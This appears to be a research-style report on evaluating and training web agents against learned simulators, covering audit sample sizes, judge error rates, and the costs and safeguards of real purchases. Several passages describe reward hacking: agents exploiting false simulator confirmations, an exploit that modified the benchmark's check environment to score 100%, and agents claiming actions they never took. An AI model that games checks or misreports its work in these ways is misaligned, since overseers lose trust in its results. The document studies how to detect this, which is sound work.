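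## How many real rollouts does it take to check reward and progress?

A developer needs a fairly small sample of rollouts to check whether a simulator's rewards are reliable. If one in twenty rewarded rollouts is a false success, checking 59 of them at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one false success. Checking whether the agent is improving takes far more rollouts. Detecting a fall in its real success rate from 30% to 25% takes about 1,250 real rollouts at each checkpoint (each saved version of the policy).

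### False rewards and real progress

The reward and progress checks can disagree. In *AdvSim2Real*, many simulated successes failed in a real browser, yet during the first stage of training the agent's success rate on 150 test tasks rose from 74.9% to 79.3% in the simulator and from 25.6% to 44.4% in the browser. A developer who checked only for false rewards might have abandoned a method that was working.

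Sound rewards don't guarantee general progress either. In *ENVS*, Zhou, Zhong and colleagues (2026) trained desktop agents on sessions that a program had verified in real software. They tested on 86 training tasks and 214 held-out ones, counting a task as solved if any of eight attempts succeeded. With pop-ups and other interruptions, their agent solved 88.4% of the training tasks and an agent trained with a form of GRPO solved 62.8%, but both solved 5.1% of the held-out tasks. The held-out tasks were harder, because the training set contained only tasks that the starting model sometimes solved. Even so, testing on the training tasks alone would have suggested a large lead.

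### Why a judge can't detect a plausible false page

In the checkout example, the judge's record shows an order without a phone number, followed by an ordinary confirmation page. In a shop where the phone number is optional, the same actions would produce the same record. However capable the judge is, it therefore has to give both shops the same verdict and will be wrong about one of them.

A judge can catch a page that contradicts an earlier one, such as a confirmation for a different product, or one that conflicts with general knowledge about how shops work. Neither check helps with a page that is plausible but false. DynaWeb's judge has this weakness because it reads only the simulated rollout. In DreamGym, Chen and colleagues use the same model to generate pages and rewards, so a single mistake about checkout can produce both a false confirmation and the reward for it.

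Failures can be hard to detect on real pages too. *AutoWebWorld* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) points out that a page may change after a click on "Add to cart" without showing whether the cart now holds the right item, quantity and discount. Wu, Peng and colleagues instead generate working websites from explicit rules, so that a program can read each site's internal state. Their verified sessions cost $0.04 each, compared with $0.15 to $1.00 in the real-site datasets they list.

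### Error rates of programs, models and people

A check of the site's final state is usually the best evidence. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) present *Veritas*, a system that writes checking programs. It gives the final state priority over the session record, because an agent can write that it has canceled a booking without canceling it. The checking program must also run where the agent can't reach it. They cite an exploit that scored 100% on three coding benchmarks without solving any tasks, because the checks ran in an environment the agent could modify.

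Benchmark programs often reject good work. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) reviewed 150 rollouts that five benchmarks had marked as failures. They found that 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong, either because the program had rejected a valid result or because the task was impossible. They detected no errors in 24 cases from WorkArena, whose programs inspect records in business software, and 5 errors in 23 cases from WebArena, which also compares answers with expected text.

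Such errors can make an agent's performance appear to change when it barely has. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, Gan, He and colleagues (2026) reviewed GPT-5.5's failed rollouts on all 165 tasks under four settings and found 9 to 14 additional successes in each setting. In one comparison, when they raised the step limit from 15 to 25, the automatic count of solved tasks fell from 49 to 43, but the count after human review fell only from 58 to 57.

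Neither audit reviewed the rollouts marked as successes, so neither could find false successes. In *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) had experts label 1,302 web sessions regardless of their official result. Of the sessions that the benchmarks' rules accepted, 83.8% were real successes, but the rules accepted only 55.9% of all real successes. For each of the 12 model judges they tested, fewer than 70% of the sessions it accepted were real successes. One judge's output described a box of cereal as bought when the agent had only put it in the cart.

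Newer judges make fewer of these mistakes. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compares its Universal Verifier with two widely used judges on two sets of human-labeled sessions. The Universal Verifier writes a list of criteria for each task and looks for the screenshots most relevant to each criterion. In the table, the first number in each pair is from the paper's internal set of 140 sessions, and the second is from 106 sessions labeled by outside annotators. The last column is calculated for an agent with a true success rate of 13%.

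| Judge | Failures it accepts | Successes it rejects | Share of its reported successes that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's judge, with GPT-4o | 45% / 60% | 24% / 12% | 20% / 18% |
| WebJudge, with o4-mini | 22% / 40% | 33% / 12% | 31% / 25% |
| Universal Verifier, with GPT-5.2 | 1% / 8% | 32% / 31% | 91% / 56% |

A weak agent fails so often that even if a judge accepts only a modest share of its failures, they outnumber its real successes. The judge's overall agreement with people hides this problem. *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025) reports that WebJudge agrees with people about 84 to 86% of the time, which makes it look much more reliable than the table does. *StructAgent* (2026) tested a similar judge on 150 sessions and found 86% agreement, with 7 false successes and 14 false failures.

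Judges do better when they also see evidence that the page doesn't show. *WebRetriever* (2026) describes a judge that also reads the requests a page sends while the agent works. This judge agreed with people 97% of the time, compared with 85 to 87% for WebJudge. *Fara-1.5* (2026) uses a model to judge how a task changed a site's database, and reports fewer wrong labels than with the Universal Verifier. A simulator that only predicts pages has no real requests or database, so these methods need working software.

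Human review also has limits. In a study by Lù and colleagues, two expert annotators agreed on 89.3% of the sessions they both labeled, and *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) found 88.4% agreement for phone tasks. When Rosset and colleagues showed annotators the Universal Verifier's reasoning, the annotators changed 16.6% of their verdicts, nearly always from success to failure. Some had probably missed a mistake, but others may have deferred to the verifier. People are most useful for settling disputed cases and finding faults in the checking program.

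### Random and targeted checks of rewards

To audit the simulator's rewards, a developer can replay a rewarded rollout's actions on a hosted copy of the site and check the final state. A replay can fail simply because the simulator invented a button that the real page lacks, so it helps to record the cause of each failure. A fresh attempt at the same task shows whether the policy can complete it without that button.

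The sample size depends on how rare the false successes are. If a fraction f of rewarded rollouts is false, the chance of finding at least one in n random checks is

$$1 - (1-f)^n.$$

The chance of finding at least one false verdict reaches 95% at 59 checks when 5% of verdicts are false, and at 299 checks when 1% are. Estimating the rate of false verdicts accurately takes more checks than finding one example. *ANCHOR* (2026) had people review 100 randomly chosen sessions that a model had accepted, and they agreed with 87 of the verdicts. The 95% confidence interval for the agreement rate was 79.0% to 92.2%.

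Real checks find more errors when they target the kinds of rollouts most likely to have false rewards. Suppose 1,000 simulated rollouts earn a reward, and 100 of them involve a checkout. The reward is false for 60% of the checkout rollouts and 5% of the others, or 10.5% overall. If the developer can run 50 real checks, using them all on checkout rollouts would find about 30 false rewards on average, compared with about 5 for a random sample of all 1,000.

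| Which rollouts the developer checks | False successes found, on average | Unadjusted estimate of the false share | Standard error after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 at random | 5 | 10.5% | 4.3 points (no weighting needed) |
| 50 checkouts | 30 | 60% | No overall estimate possible |
| 25 checkouts and 25 others | 16 | 32.5% | 4.0 points |

Checking only checkout rollouts finds the most false successes but makes the simulator look almost six times worse than it is. The split sample's raw figure is also biased, but the developer can correct it by weighting checkouts at 10% and the other rollouts at 90%, their true shares. The corrected estimate of the overall rate is slightly better than the random sample's, and the split sample finds three times as many errors.

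The correction works only if every rewarded rollout had some known chance of selection. A rule that picks only the most surprising results or only the highest rewards breaks this condition, and the highest rewards are also the most likely to contain an error in the agent's favor. In the automated-research experiment by Lin and colleagues, real runs of the highest-rated proposals were the best way to correct the simulator, but they would have been a poor way to measure its average error. A developer who needs to do both can choose some checks for their likely value and the rest at random.

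An audit limited to rewarded rollouts can only lower the estimated success rate, whereas the audits by Dong and colleagues and Gan and colleagues could only raise it. A smaller random sample of unrewarded rollouts would show whether the simulator also rejects actions that work.

### The sample needed to measure progress

If a policy's true success rate is p, the standard error of its measured rate over n independent rollouts is

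$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

For a 13% success rate on WebArena-Lite's 165 tasks, the standard error is 2.6 points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 8% to 18%. Differences of one or two tasks, like most of the differences after DreamGym's real phase, are well within this margin of error.

Comparing two checkpoints takes a larger sample because both scores are uncertain. At the usual 5% significance level, the number of rollouts per checkpoint that gives an 80% chance of detecting a change from $p_1$ to $p_2$ is approximately

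$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}.$$

Detecting a fall from 30% to 25% requires about 1,250 rollouts at each checkpoint, and detecting a fall from 30% to 20% requires about 290. With ten checkpoints and ten steps per rollout, monitoring for the smaller change takes about 125,000 real steps, more than the 80,000 Chen and colleagues used to train each of their comparison agents entirely on real experience. Monitoring for the larger change takes about 29,000, almost six times as many as DreamGym's real training phase.

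Errors in the check increase these numbers because they hide part of the change. The next table uses the error rates Rosset and colleagues measured on their internal set, on the assumption that those rates stay the same throughout training.

| Check | How a fall from 30% to 20% appears | Rollouts per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect check | 10.0 points | 290 |
| Universal Verifier | 6.7 points | 510 |
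| WebJudge | 4.5 points | 1,700 |
| WebVoyager's judge | 3.1 points | 4,100 |

A reliable check of the final state can therefore save more browser sessions than any statistical refinement. Assuming constant error rates is also optimistic, because a policy trained on rewards from the same judge may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

Using the same tasks at every checkpoint reduces the number of tasks needed, because differences in task difficulty cancel out. When Gan and colleagues added written guidance to GPT-5.5's prompt, the result changed on 13 of the 165 tasks under one step limit and 34 under the other. If outcomes changed that often between two checkpoints, detecting a 5-point fall would take roughly 250 to 640 tasks instead of 1,250. Even the larger of their two gains, a net six tasks, was not statistically significant (p = 0.39).

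Repeating a small set of tasks helps less when the developer wants to know how the agent will do on new tasks. Suppose the agent succeeds 90% of the time on a quarter of tasks and 10% of the time on the rest. Eight attempts at each of 165 tasks measure its success rate on those tasks with a standard error of 0.8 percentage points. If the same 1,320 rollouts are used to estimate its success rate on other tasks of the same kind, the standard error is 2.8 points, only a little better than the 3.6 points from one attempt per task.

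### A monitoring procedure and stopping rule

These numbers favor a procedure that looks for large declines and checks the rewards separately:

1. Before training, set aside two groups of real tasks, one for monitoring and one for the final test. Keep both out of the policy's training and out of the simulator's recordings.
2. At each checkpoint, run the monitoring tasks in the simulator and on a hosted copy, with a program that checks the site's final state.
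3. Check a random sample of the latest rewarded training rollouts, plus some from tasks with near-perfect simulated success.
4. Pause simulated training if real success falls by more than a limit chosen in advance while simulated success holds steady or rises.
5. Repeat the comparison with fresh rollouts. If the fall persists, return to the earlier checkpoint and correct the simulator or remove the affected tasks.
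6. Choose the final checkpoint from the monitoring results, then run it once on the final test.

Keeping the monitoring tasks out of the recordings matters because the simulator may reproduce familiar pages unusually well. Simulated and real success would then agree on the monitoring tasks but differ on others.

The limit in step 4 is a trade-off between false alarms and missed declines. With 290 rollouts per checkpoint and a true success rate that stays at 30%, a measured fall of at least 7.5 points happens by chance about 2.4% of the time. Over nine comparisons, the chance of at least one false alarm could approach 20%. Repeating each alarming comparison with fresh rollouts of both checkpoints lowers that chance to less than 1%, but a real fall of 10 points would then trigger both alarms only about 58% of the time at any one checkpoint. A developer who fears serious harm might therefore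 pause on the first alarm and investigate.

A constant gap between simulated and real success is not a good reason to stop training. *PrimeSim* (2026) compared eight robot policies in a learned simulator and in the standard benchmark it imitated. An ordinary version of the simulator underrated the three strongest policies by 12 to 18 points. In a simulator like that, success could level off while the agent was still improving. If both simulated and real success fall, unstable training is a more likely cause than exploitation.

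The final test has to stay separate because picking the checkpoint with the best score tends to overstate how good that checkpoint is. Suppose ten checkpoints all have a true success rate of 30%, and each gets 290 independent rollouts. The best of the ten will score about 34% on average, by luck. Testing the chosen checkpoint once on unused tasks avoids this bias. If the developer changes the method after seeing the final result, those tasks become monitoring tasks, and the next version needs new ones for its final test.

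### Adding simulated runs to a small real sample

Simulated rollouts can make a real sample go further if the developer measures their bias. The technique, called prediction-powered inference, runs n tasks in both the simulator and the browser, and N more in the simulator alone. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, apply it to robots. One version of the estimate is

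$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i - f_i),$$

where f is a simulated result and y a real one. The first term is the average simulated success over many tasks. The second is the average difference between real and simulated results on the paired tasks, which removes the simulator's bias. The developer has to choose the paired tasks at random, because paired tasks chosen for their surprising results would exaggerate the correction.

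Suppose there are 100 paired tasks and 2,000 additional simulated ones. Real success is 30%, simulated success is 35%, and the two results disagree on 15% of the paired tasks. The standard error is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.15 - 0.05^2}{100} + \frac{0.35\times 0.65}{2000}} = 0.040,$$

or 4.0 points, compared with 4.6 for the 100 real rollouts alone. The 2,000 simulated rollouts are worth about 32 extra real ones.

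A developer can multiply the simulated results by a weight between 0 and 1 in both terms, and the estimate stays unbiased if the weight is fixed in advance. *Multifidelity Reinforcement Learning with Control Variates* (2022) shows that, with plentiful simulated data, the best weight multiplies the variance by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between real and simulated results. In the example, the best weight is about 0.6, which lowers the standard error to 3.5 points.

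The benefit shrinks as exploitation grows. In the next table, real success stays at 30% and the sample sizes don't change, so real rollouts alone would always give a standard error of 4.6 points.

| Simulated success | Tasks solved only in the simulator | Tasks solved only in the browser | Standard error at full weight | Standard error at best weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 10% | 5% | 4.0 | 3.5 |
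| 50% | 23% | 3% | 4.8 | 3.9 |
| 68% | 40% | 2% | 5.4 | 4.3 |
| 100% | 70% | 0% | 4.6 | 4.6 |

In the third row, which resembles the disagreement in *AdvSim2Real*, giving simulated results full weight makes the estimate less precise than using the real rollouts alone. In the last row, every simulated rollout succeeds, so the simulator provides no information about which tasks the agent can do. The method therefore helps least in cases like these, where a developer most needs to measure real performance.

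Badithela and colleagues found a similar pattern on a physical robot arm. With 60 paired tests, the method reduced the number of real trials needed by more than 25% when the correlation between real and simulated scores was 0.72, and by more than 20% when it was 0.59. When the correlation was close to zero, the method did not reduce the number at all. To make the simulated scores more predictive, they averaged many simulated runs from slightly different starting positions for each real run. A web agent developer could average several simulated rollouts of each task.

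The same idea can also reduce noise in training. *A Multi-Fidelity Control Variate Approach for Policy Gradient Estimation* (2025) estimates the direction of a policy update from real rollouts and uses simulated ones to cancel some of the random variation:

$$Z = X_{\text{real}} - c\,(X_{\text{sim}} - \mu_{\text{sim}}).$$

$X_{\text{real}}$ and $X_{\text{sim}}$ are the update directions from a matched pair of rollouts, $\mu_{\text{sim}}$ is the average direction over many simulated rollouts, and $c$ is a weight. Because the term in brackets averages to zero, a simulator that wrongly confirms orders can't push the average update toward leaving the phone number empty, as it can in an ordinary mixed batch. But the method needs real rollouts for every update, and with a poor simulator those updates are nearly as noisy as they would be without one.

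Neither prediction-powered inference nor multi-fidelity policy gradients appears to have been tried on web agents. Prediction-powered inference would be easy to test on WebArena, where developers can run the same tasks in a simulator and on the hosted sites. Matching rollouts for policy updates would be harder. Once the simulator's search results differ from the real shop's, the agent clicks on different products, and the two rollouts diverge further with every step.

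## What does a real check cost when the action has consequences?

A session in a real browser costs a few cents, but an unwanted order can cost hundreds of times more. Developers can therefore afford plenty of real practice at reading pages but very little at placing orders. Most safeguards stop the agent before the costly step or move that step to a copy of the site, so developers never check the simulator's predictions of what happens next against the real site.

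### Browser and model time

Two 2026 projects measured the computing time needed for rollouts on live websites. In a speed test, *WebGym* (Bai, Taymanov and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,800 rollouts averaging 13.2 steps in 30 minutes, using 128 processor cores and 24 Nvidia H100 chips, or 24 chip-seconds per rollout. *OpenWebRL* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports about 300 chip-hours on B200s, a newer Nvidia chip, for the roughly 54,000 rollouts in its main training run. That is 20 chip-seconds per rollout, including the updates to the policy.

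Yang and colleagues also used GPT-4.1 to judge the outcomes. A typical run needed 43,200 calls, which cost about $545, or 1.3 cents each. If a chip costs $4 an hour, a judged rollout on a live site costs about 4 cents.

Live practice raised a 4-billion-parameter agent's average success rate on three live benchmarks from 52.0% to 68.4%. When an untrained 8-billion-parameter model was used as the judge to save money, the agent earned higher training rewards but did much worse when tested. A judge of the same size, trained on GPT-4.1's verdicts on 12,500 rollouts, gave almost the same result as GPT-4.1.

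Delay alone is a weak reason to avoid real browsers. Hu and colleagues describe interface delay as a bottleneck that is pushing the field towards simulators. Kar, Bachmann and colleagues (2026), in *Weblica*, cut the delay from about 1.5 seconds per action to between 0.05 and 0.15 seconds by serving websites from their own machines, but training as a whole became only 30 to 40% faster because most of the time was spent running and updating the model. A simulator also needs time to write each page.

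### Blocked sessions and access rules

Many live sessions end without testing the agent. Yang and colleagues inspected 100 failed sessions and attributed 51 of them to pages that didn't load, access restrictions and CAPTCHAs. They ran these sessions without the paid browser service they used for their official scores. That service solves CAPTCHAs and keeps connections stable. If half of an agent's sessions fail and half of those failures have these causes, a quarter of the budget is wasted, and the cost per usable rollout rises from 4 cents to about 5.

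Sessions wasted on technical failures don't have to mislead the policy. Yang and colleagues can remove these rollouts from the update, whereas DreamGym trained on them in its real phase on WebArena.

Blocking also changes which sites the agent learns from. Bai and colleagues keep a list of sites that block access and avoid them in later training. This saves money, but the real experience then comes only from sites that allow automated visitors. If banks and large shops are more likely to block them, the agent gets the least real practice on the sites where a mistake would be most expensive.

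The law on automated shopping is changing too. In March 2026, a US court temporarily barred the AI company Perplexity's shopping agent from Amazon (PYMNTS, *Appeals Court Overturns Ban on Perplexity AI Shopping Agents on Amazon*, 2026). The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, vacated the order on August 4. It thought Amazon was unlikely to prove that the tool had "accessed" Amazon's servers in violation of computer hacking laws (Law360, *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot*). According to Rijo's *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (2026), the ruling's central point is that the user, not Perplexity, accesses the site. The court left its decision in place on September 10 (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

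That reasoning applies less well to a training run, because the developer is using the site and no customer has asked for the order. A ruling on a preliminary injunction under hacking law also doesn't settle whether training breaks a site's terms of use. The site may still try to block the sessions or close the account.

### The expected cost of three checks

The expected cost of a real check is

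$$C = c + pL,$$

where c is the running cost, p is the probability of a harmful act and L is the loss if it happens. The table applies this to the fax machine task, with the machine priced at $279.49. The 5 cents come from the figures above, and the other numbers are assumptions. An accidental order is assumed to lose the full price. A deliberate test order costs $20 in shipping and staff time to return, and one in 50 can't be returned.

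| Check | Running cost c | Harmful act | Probability p | Expected cost C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the product page | $0.05 | Accidental order | 1 in 100,000 | $0.05 |
| Filling the basket | $0.05 | Accidental order | 1 in 1,000 | $0.33 |
| Placing an order and returning the machine | $20.05 | Order that can't be returned | 1 in 50 | $25.64 |

For the basket check, the rare accident costs more than five times as much as the computing. For the order check, most of the cost arises even when the agent makes no mistakes, because the order buys a fax machine that nobody wanted.

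At these prices, a training run of 54,000 rollouts would cost about $2,900 if the agent only read pages, $18,000 if it filled baskets and $1.4 million if it placed orders. But the 59 random checks from the reward audit would cost only about $1,500 with real orders. So in a case like this, real purchases are affordable for auditing a simulator but not for training the agent.

Human supervision raises c and lowers p. Suppose a reviewer costs $1 per run and catches 80% of harmful acts. Supervision then pays for itself only if 0.8pL is more than $1. For a $279.49 loss, p would have to be above about 1 in 220. By that standard, reviewing every basket costs more than it saves.

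L should include losses to other people. The seller has to pack and restock the machine, no matter who pays for the return. *WebGuard* (2025), a dataset for training models to recognize risky web actions, gives scheduling a test drive as an example of an action that can affect both the user and the website. A false booking costs the developer nothing, but a salesperson may wait for a customer who never comes.

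Expected cost is a poor guide when one mistake could be ruinous. A 1-in-100,000 chance of deleting records worth $1 million has an expected cost of $10 per run, but a small company may reasonably refuse to take that risk or impose it on its customers.

### Why rare harms are expensive to rule out

Every result so far depends on p, and a small p is hard to measure. If an agent does no harm in n independent runs, the 95% upper bound on its rate of harm is the value of p at which such a clean record would occur only 5% of the time:

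$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After 100 clean runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3%. Lowering that upper limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean runs.

Suppose the developer wants to show that the agent sends fewer than one order in 1,000 to the wrong address. With real orders at $25.64 each, 3,000 runs cost about $77,000. But the address appears on the page before the final click, so the agent can stop there. At the basket price of $0.33, the same number of runs costs about $1,000. The same approach saves money for any harm that is visible before the click, so the developer needs real orders only to test for harms that depend on how the site responds.

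A safe agent can also fail this test by bad luck. An agent with a true error rate of one in 10,000 has a 26% chance of making at least one mistake in 3,000 runs. After one mistake, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and lowering it to one in 1,000 again takes roughly 4,700 runs in total.

The calculation also assumes that the policy doesn't change. Clean runs from an early checkpoint don't count towards a bound for a later one, since training may have taught the agent a new habit. Similarly, 3,000 runs at one shop are weak evidence about another, where a different button may place the order.

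### Ways to lower the cost

Developers can reduce the probability of harm, the size of the loss or both. Each safeguard leaves something untested.

| Safeguard | What it prevents | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only live runs | Orders, messages and deletions | Everything that happens after the agent changes something |
| Test accounts | Damage to a real user's account | Saved addresses, payment methods and order history |
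| Hosted copies | Effects on the live site and its customers | The live site's own rules, and changes since the copy was made |
| Snapshots with rollback | Lasting changes to the restored system | Effects outside it, such as emails and payments |
| Stopping before the final click | The purchase itself | Whether the site accepts the order |
| Human approval | Mistakes that the reviewer notices | How often the agent would cause harm without a reviewer, unless someone records its rejected proposals |

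Read-only runs, stopping rules and approval all depend on recognizing which actions have consequences. *WebGuard* labels actions as safe, low-risk or high-risk, and reports that the models it tested often classified consequential actions as safe or low-risk. A rule that blocks "Place Order" won't stop a purchase made through a button labeled "Continue". A stricter rule could block every request that sends data to the site, but it would also disable many search forms.

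A test account protects the user more than the seller, because an order placed on a live shop still reaches a warehouse. Yang and colleagues run each rollout in an isolated browser, which keeps cookies and crashes from one rollout from affecting the next, but resetting the browser can't cancel an order stored on the shop's server.

Hosted copies vary in how much of a site they reproduce. WebArena's shop can reject an order, but copies like this can be hard to run in large numbers, as with DreamGym's four-server limit. Kar and colleagues built two kinds that need fewer resources. One replays recorded traffic from real websites and provides 15,600 environments, and the other consists of about 2,800 sites written by a coding agent.

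Neither the replayed recordings nor the generated sites reliably test a checkout form. When the replay system has no exact match for a request, it falls back on looser matches, so an order without a phone number could return the confirmation page recorded for a complete order. Kar and colleagues also kept only the recordings in which an agent had completed the task, so rejected orders are probably rare in them. The generated sites have no server and save the cart in the browser, and they require a phone number only if the coding agent wrote that rule.

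Snapshots work well for undoing deletions inside a system the developer controls. If an agent deletes a project on a hosted copy, restoring the database brings the project back. But if the deletion also triggered an email to everyone on the project, restoring the database doesn't unsend it.

Human approval can also be used to estimate p. If a reviewer records every harmful action the agent proposes, the developer gets the estimate without suffering the loss. At $1 per review, 3,000 reviews cost $3,000, far less than 3,000 real orders. The estimate still misses harms the reviewer can't foresee, such as an order placed by a button that doesn't lead to a confirmation page first.

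### When the final click is always simulated

Suppose a developer adds real rollouts to the training batch but stops each one just before "Place Order" and rewards the agent for getting that far. In the simulator, leaving out the phone number still raises the success rate by g. In the real rollouts, attempts with and without the number earn the same reward, so the real loss l is measured as zero. The break-even real share, g/(g + l), is then 100%, so training favors leaving the field empty even if 99% of the batch is real.

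A stricter judge could look at the form before the click and withhold the reward if the field is empty. That works only if someone already knows that the shop requires the number, which is what the real order would have revealed.

The same gap makes the simulator look more accurate than it is. If it is wrong on 2% of ordinary steps and 40% of final clicks, a test on real sessions that all stop before the final click would measure an error rate of 2%, and collecting more such sessions would make the developer more confident in the wrong figure. Retraining on those sessions can't correct the simulator's errors on final clicks either.

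The arrangement that looks safest therefore checks the agent least on the steps where its mistakes would do the most harm. But some of these steps are much easier to check than others, depending on which way the simulator is wrong.

When the simulator wrongly confirms an order, the real shop rejects it, and a rejected order costs almost nothing. Suppose a developer runs 20 checkouts on a live shop, 19 without a phone number. If the shop rejects those 19, the bill is about $27, mostly for returning the one machine ordered properly. If the shop accepts all 20, the bill is about $513. A developer who suspects that the agent is submitting invalid orders can therefore check cheaply, starting with a single order in case the shop accepts it.

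The simulator makes a more dangerous error when it shows a harmless page where the real site acts immediately. Suppose it has learned that "Buy Now" leads to an order summary. The agent learns to click the button to see the delivery charge quickly, then go back. On a real site with one-click purchasing, the agent would buy the item every time it did this. Testing a suspected error of this kind on the real site causes the full loss whenever the suspicion is correct, so a hosted copy, a refundable item or a seller's permission is most useful here.

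### Predicting the outcome before the click

An agent can also consult a simulator while it works and execute an action only if the predicted outcome looks good. The WebDreamer paper, *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), gives irreversible actions as the main reason to do this. An agent can search by trying actions and backtracking on a hosted copy of a site, but it can't take back a purchase on a live one.

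*Web Agents with World Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2024) motivates its agent, WMA, with the example of an agent that repeatedly buys a non-refundable flight ticket. WMA uses a simulator to describe what each candidate action would change, then chooses an action based on those descriptions. With GPT-4o, this raised the success rate on WebArena from 13.1% to 16.6%. An agent that tried actions for real and backtracked reached 19.2%, but it took 748 seconds per task, compared with 140 for WMA. These success rates don't measure how many harmful actions the predictions prevented.

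*From Word to World* tested a gate for a single irreversible action, the checkout in WebShop. Before buying, the agent runs the purchase in the simulator, then goes ahead if the simulator predicts success and keeps shopping otherwise. The table shows success rates with different limits on the number of checks.

| Agent | No checks | Up to 2 | Up to 4 | Up to 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 29.4% | 32.4% | 33.9% | 36.7% |
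| GPT-4-turbo | 17.7% | 33.3% | 27.1% | 25.6% |
| GPT-5 | 51.0% | 53.3% | 53.8% | 51.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.0% | 62.0% | 65.0% | 62.0% |

The gate helped every agent, but most did worse with a limit of 50 checks than with a limit of two or four. *From Word to World* attributes this to repeated checks changing the agent's context and therefore its behavior. Another possible reason is that each rejection gives the agent another chance to have a bad purchase approved. If the gate wrongly approves one bad purchase in ten and the agent keeps proposing bad ones, the chance that at least one is approved is 19% after two checks, 65% after ten and over 99% after 50. An agent that checks repeatedly can therefore end up exploiting the simulator's mistakes, even without training.

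Success rates also don't distinguish an agent that buys the wrong machine from one that buys nothing, though only the first loses the shopper money. The comparison therefore gives no value for p in the cost formula.

The experiment was also easier than using a gate on a live shop. The simulator had learned from failed WebShop sessions as well as successful ones, because a purchase there harms nobody. Even with both kinds of session, it predicted the next page and reward exactly only 79% of the time. A simulator of a live shop would rarely have recordings of failed orders.

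### A predictor that repeats the training simulator's errors

If the gate is the same simulator that trained the agent, it provides almost no protection against habits learned in training. The agent learned to leave the phone field empty because the simulator confirmed orders without a phone number. When the agent proposes such an order on a live site, the gate predicts the same confirmation and approves it. A gate that catches 80% of randomly chosen bad orders might catch none of these, because training favored the bad orders that the gate approves.

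Using a different model helps only if it has learned something different. For example, two simulators trained on the same completed checkouts may disagree about many pages but still make the same mistake about a missing phone number.

A check that looks at the real site can bring in new information. *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (Oh, Heo and colleagues, 2026) introduces BlackSwan, a system that looks for evidence against an action before executing it. The agent first states what the action should achieve, then lists specific ways the action could be wrong. Once the list is final, the agent gathers evidence using only actions that change nothing. If the evidence confirms any suspicion, the agent drafts a different action.

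On WebShop, BlackSwan raised the success rate of a 27-billion-parameter model from 38.1% to 50.8%. Oh and colleagues tested why it worked on AppWorld, a set of tasks in nine simulated apps. Agents completed 81.6% of tasks when they asked how an action could be wrong and wrote down their suspicions before testing them, compared with 72.6% when they asked whether the action's requirements held and wrote nothing down first. Writing the suspicions down first seems to matter because a model that raises and tests its doubts at the same time tends to raise the ones it expects to dismiss.

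On three of the four models tested, the agent with extra checks completed 1.4 to 2.3 times as many tasks at 1.5 to 9.4 times the cost. At the highest figure, a 5-cent rollout would cost 47 cents, which is a small price if it prevents an unwanted order.

BlackSwan still lets many failures through. It objected to the last action in 20.7% of the tasks that failed and 2.9% of those that succeeded. One reason is that checking a proposed action can't reveal a necessary action that the agent never proposed. Another, which matters more for the checkout, is that BlackSwan doesn't block an action over a doubt that only the action could resolve. For example, a read-only check can find that a phone number is required if the form says so, but if the shop reveals the rule only after the click, BlackSwan lets the order go ahead.

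| Check before the click | Source of evidence | Would it catch the missing phone number? |
|---|---|---|
| The training simulator | The predictions that rewarded the habit | No |
| Another simulator trained on the same recordings | The same completed orders | Probably not |
| A read-only check of the live form | The current page | Yes, if the form marks the field as required |
| A trial order on a hosted copy | The copy's own software | Yes, if the copy has the live shop's rule |

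When a gate blocks an order during live training, it prevents a possible loss, but it also prevents the developer from learning what the shop would have done. If the gate was wrong, the developer doesn't find out, and the simulator isn't corrected. Developers can recover some of that information by recording each blocked action and the state of the page, then trying the action later on a hosted copy. In the few cases where the copy and the simulator disagree, a real order may be worth the $25.
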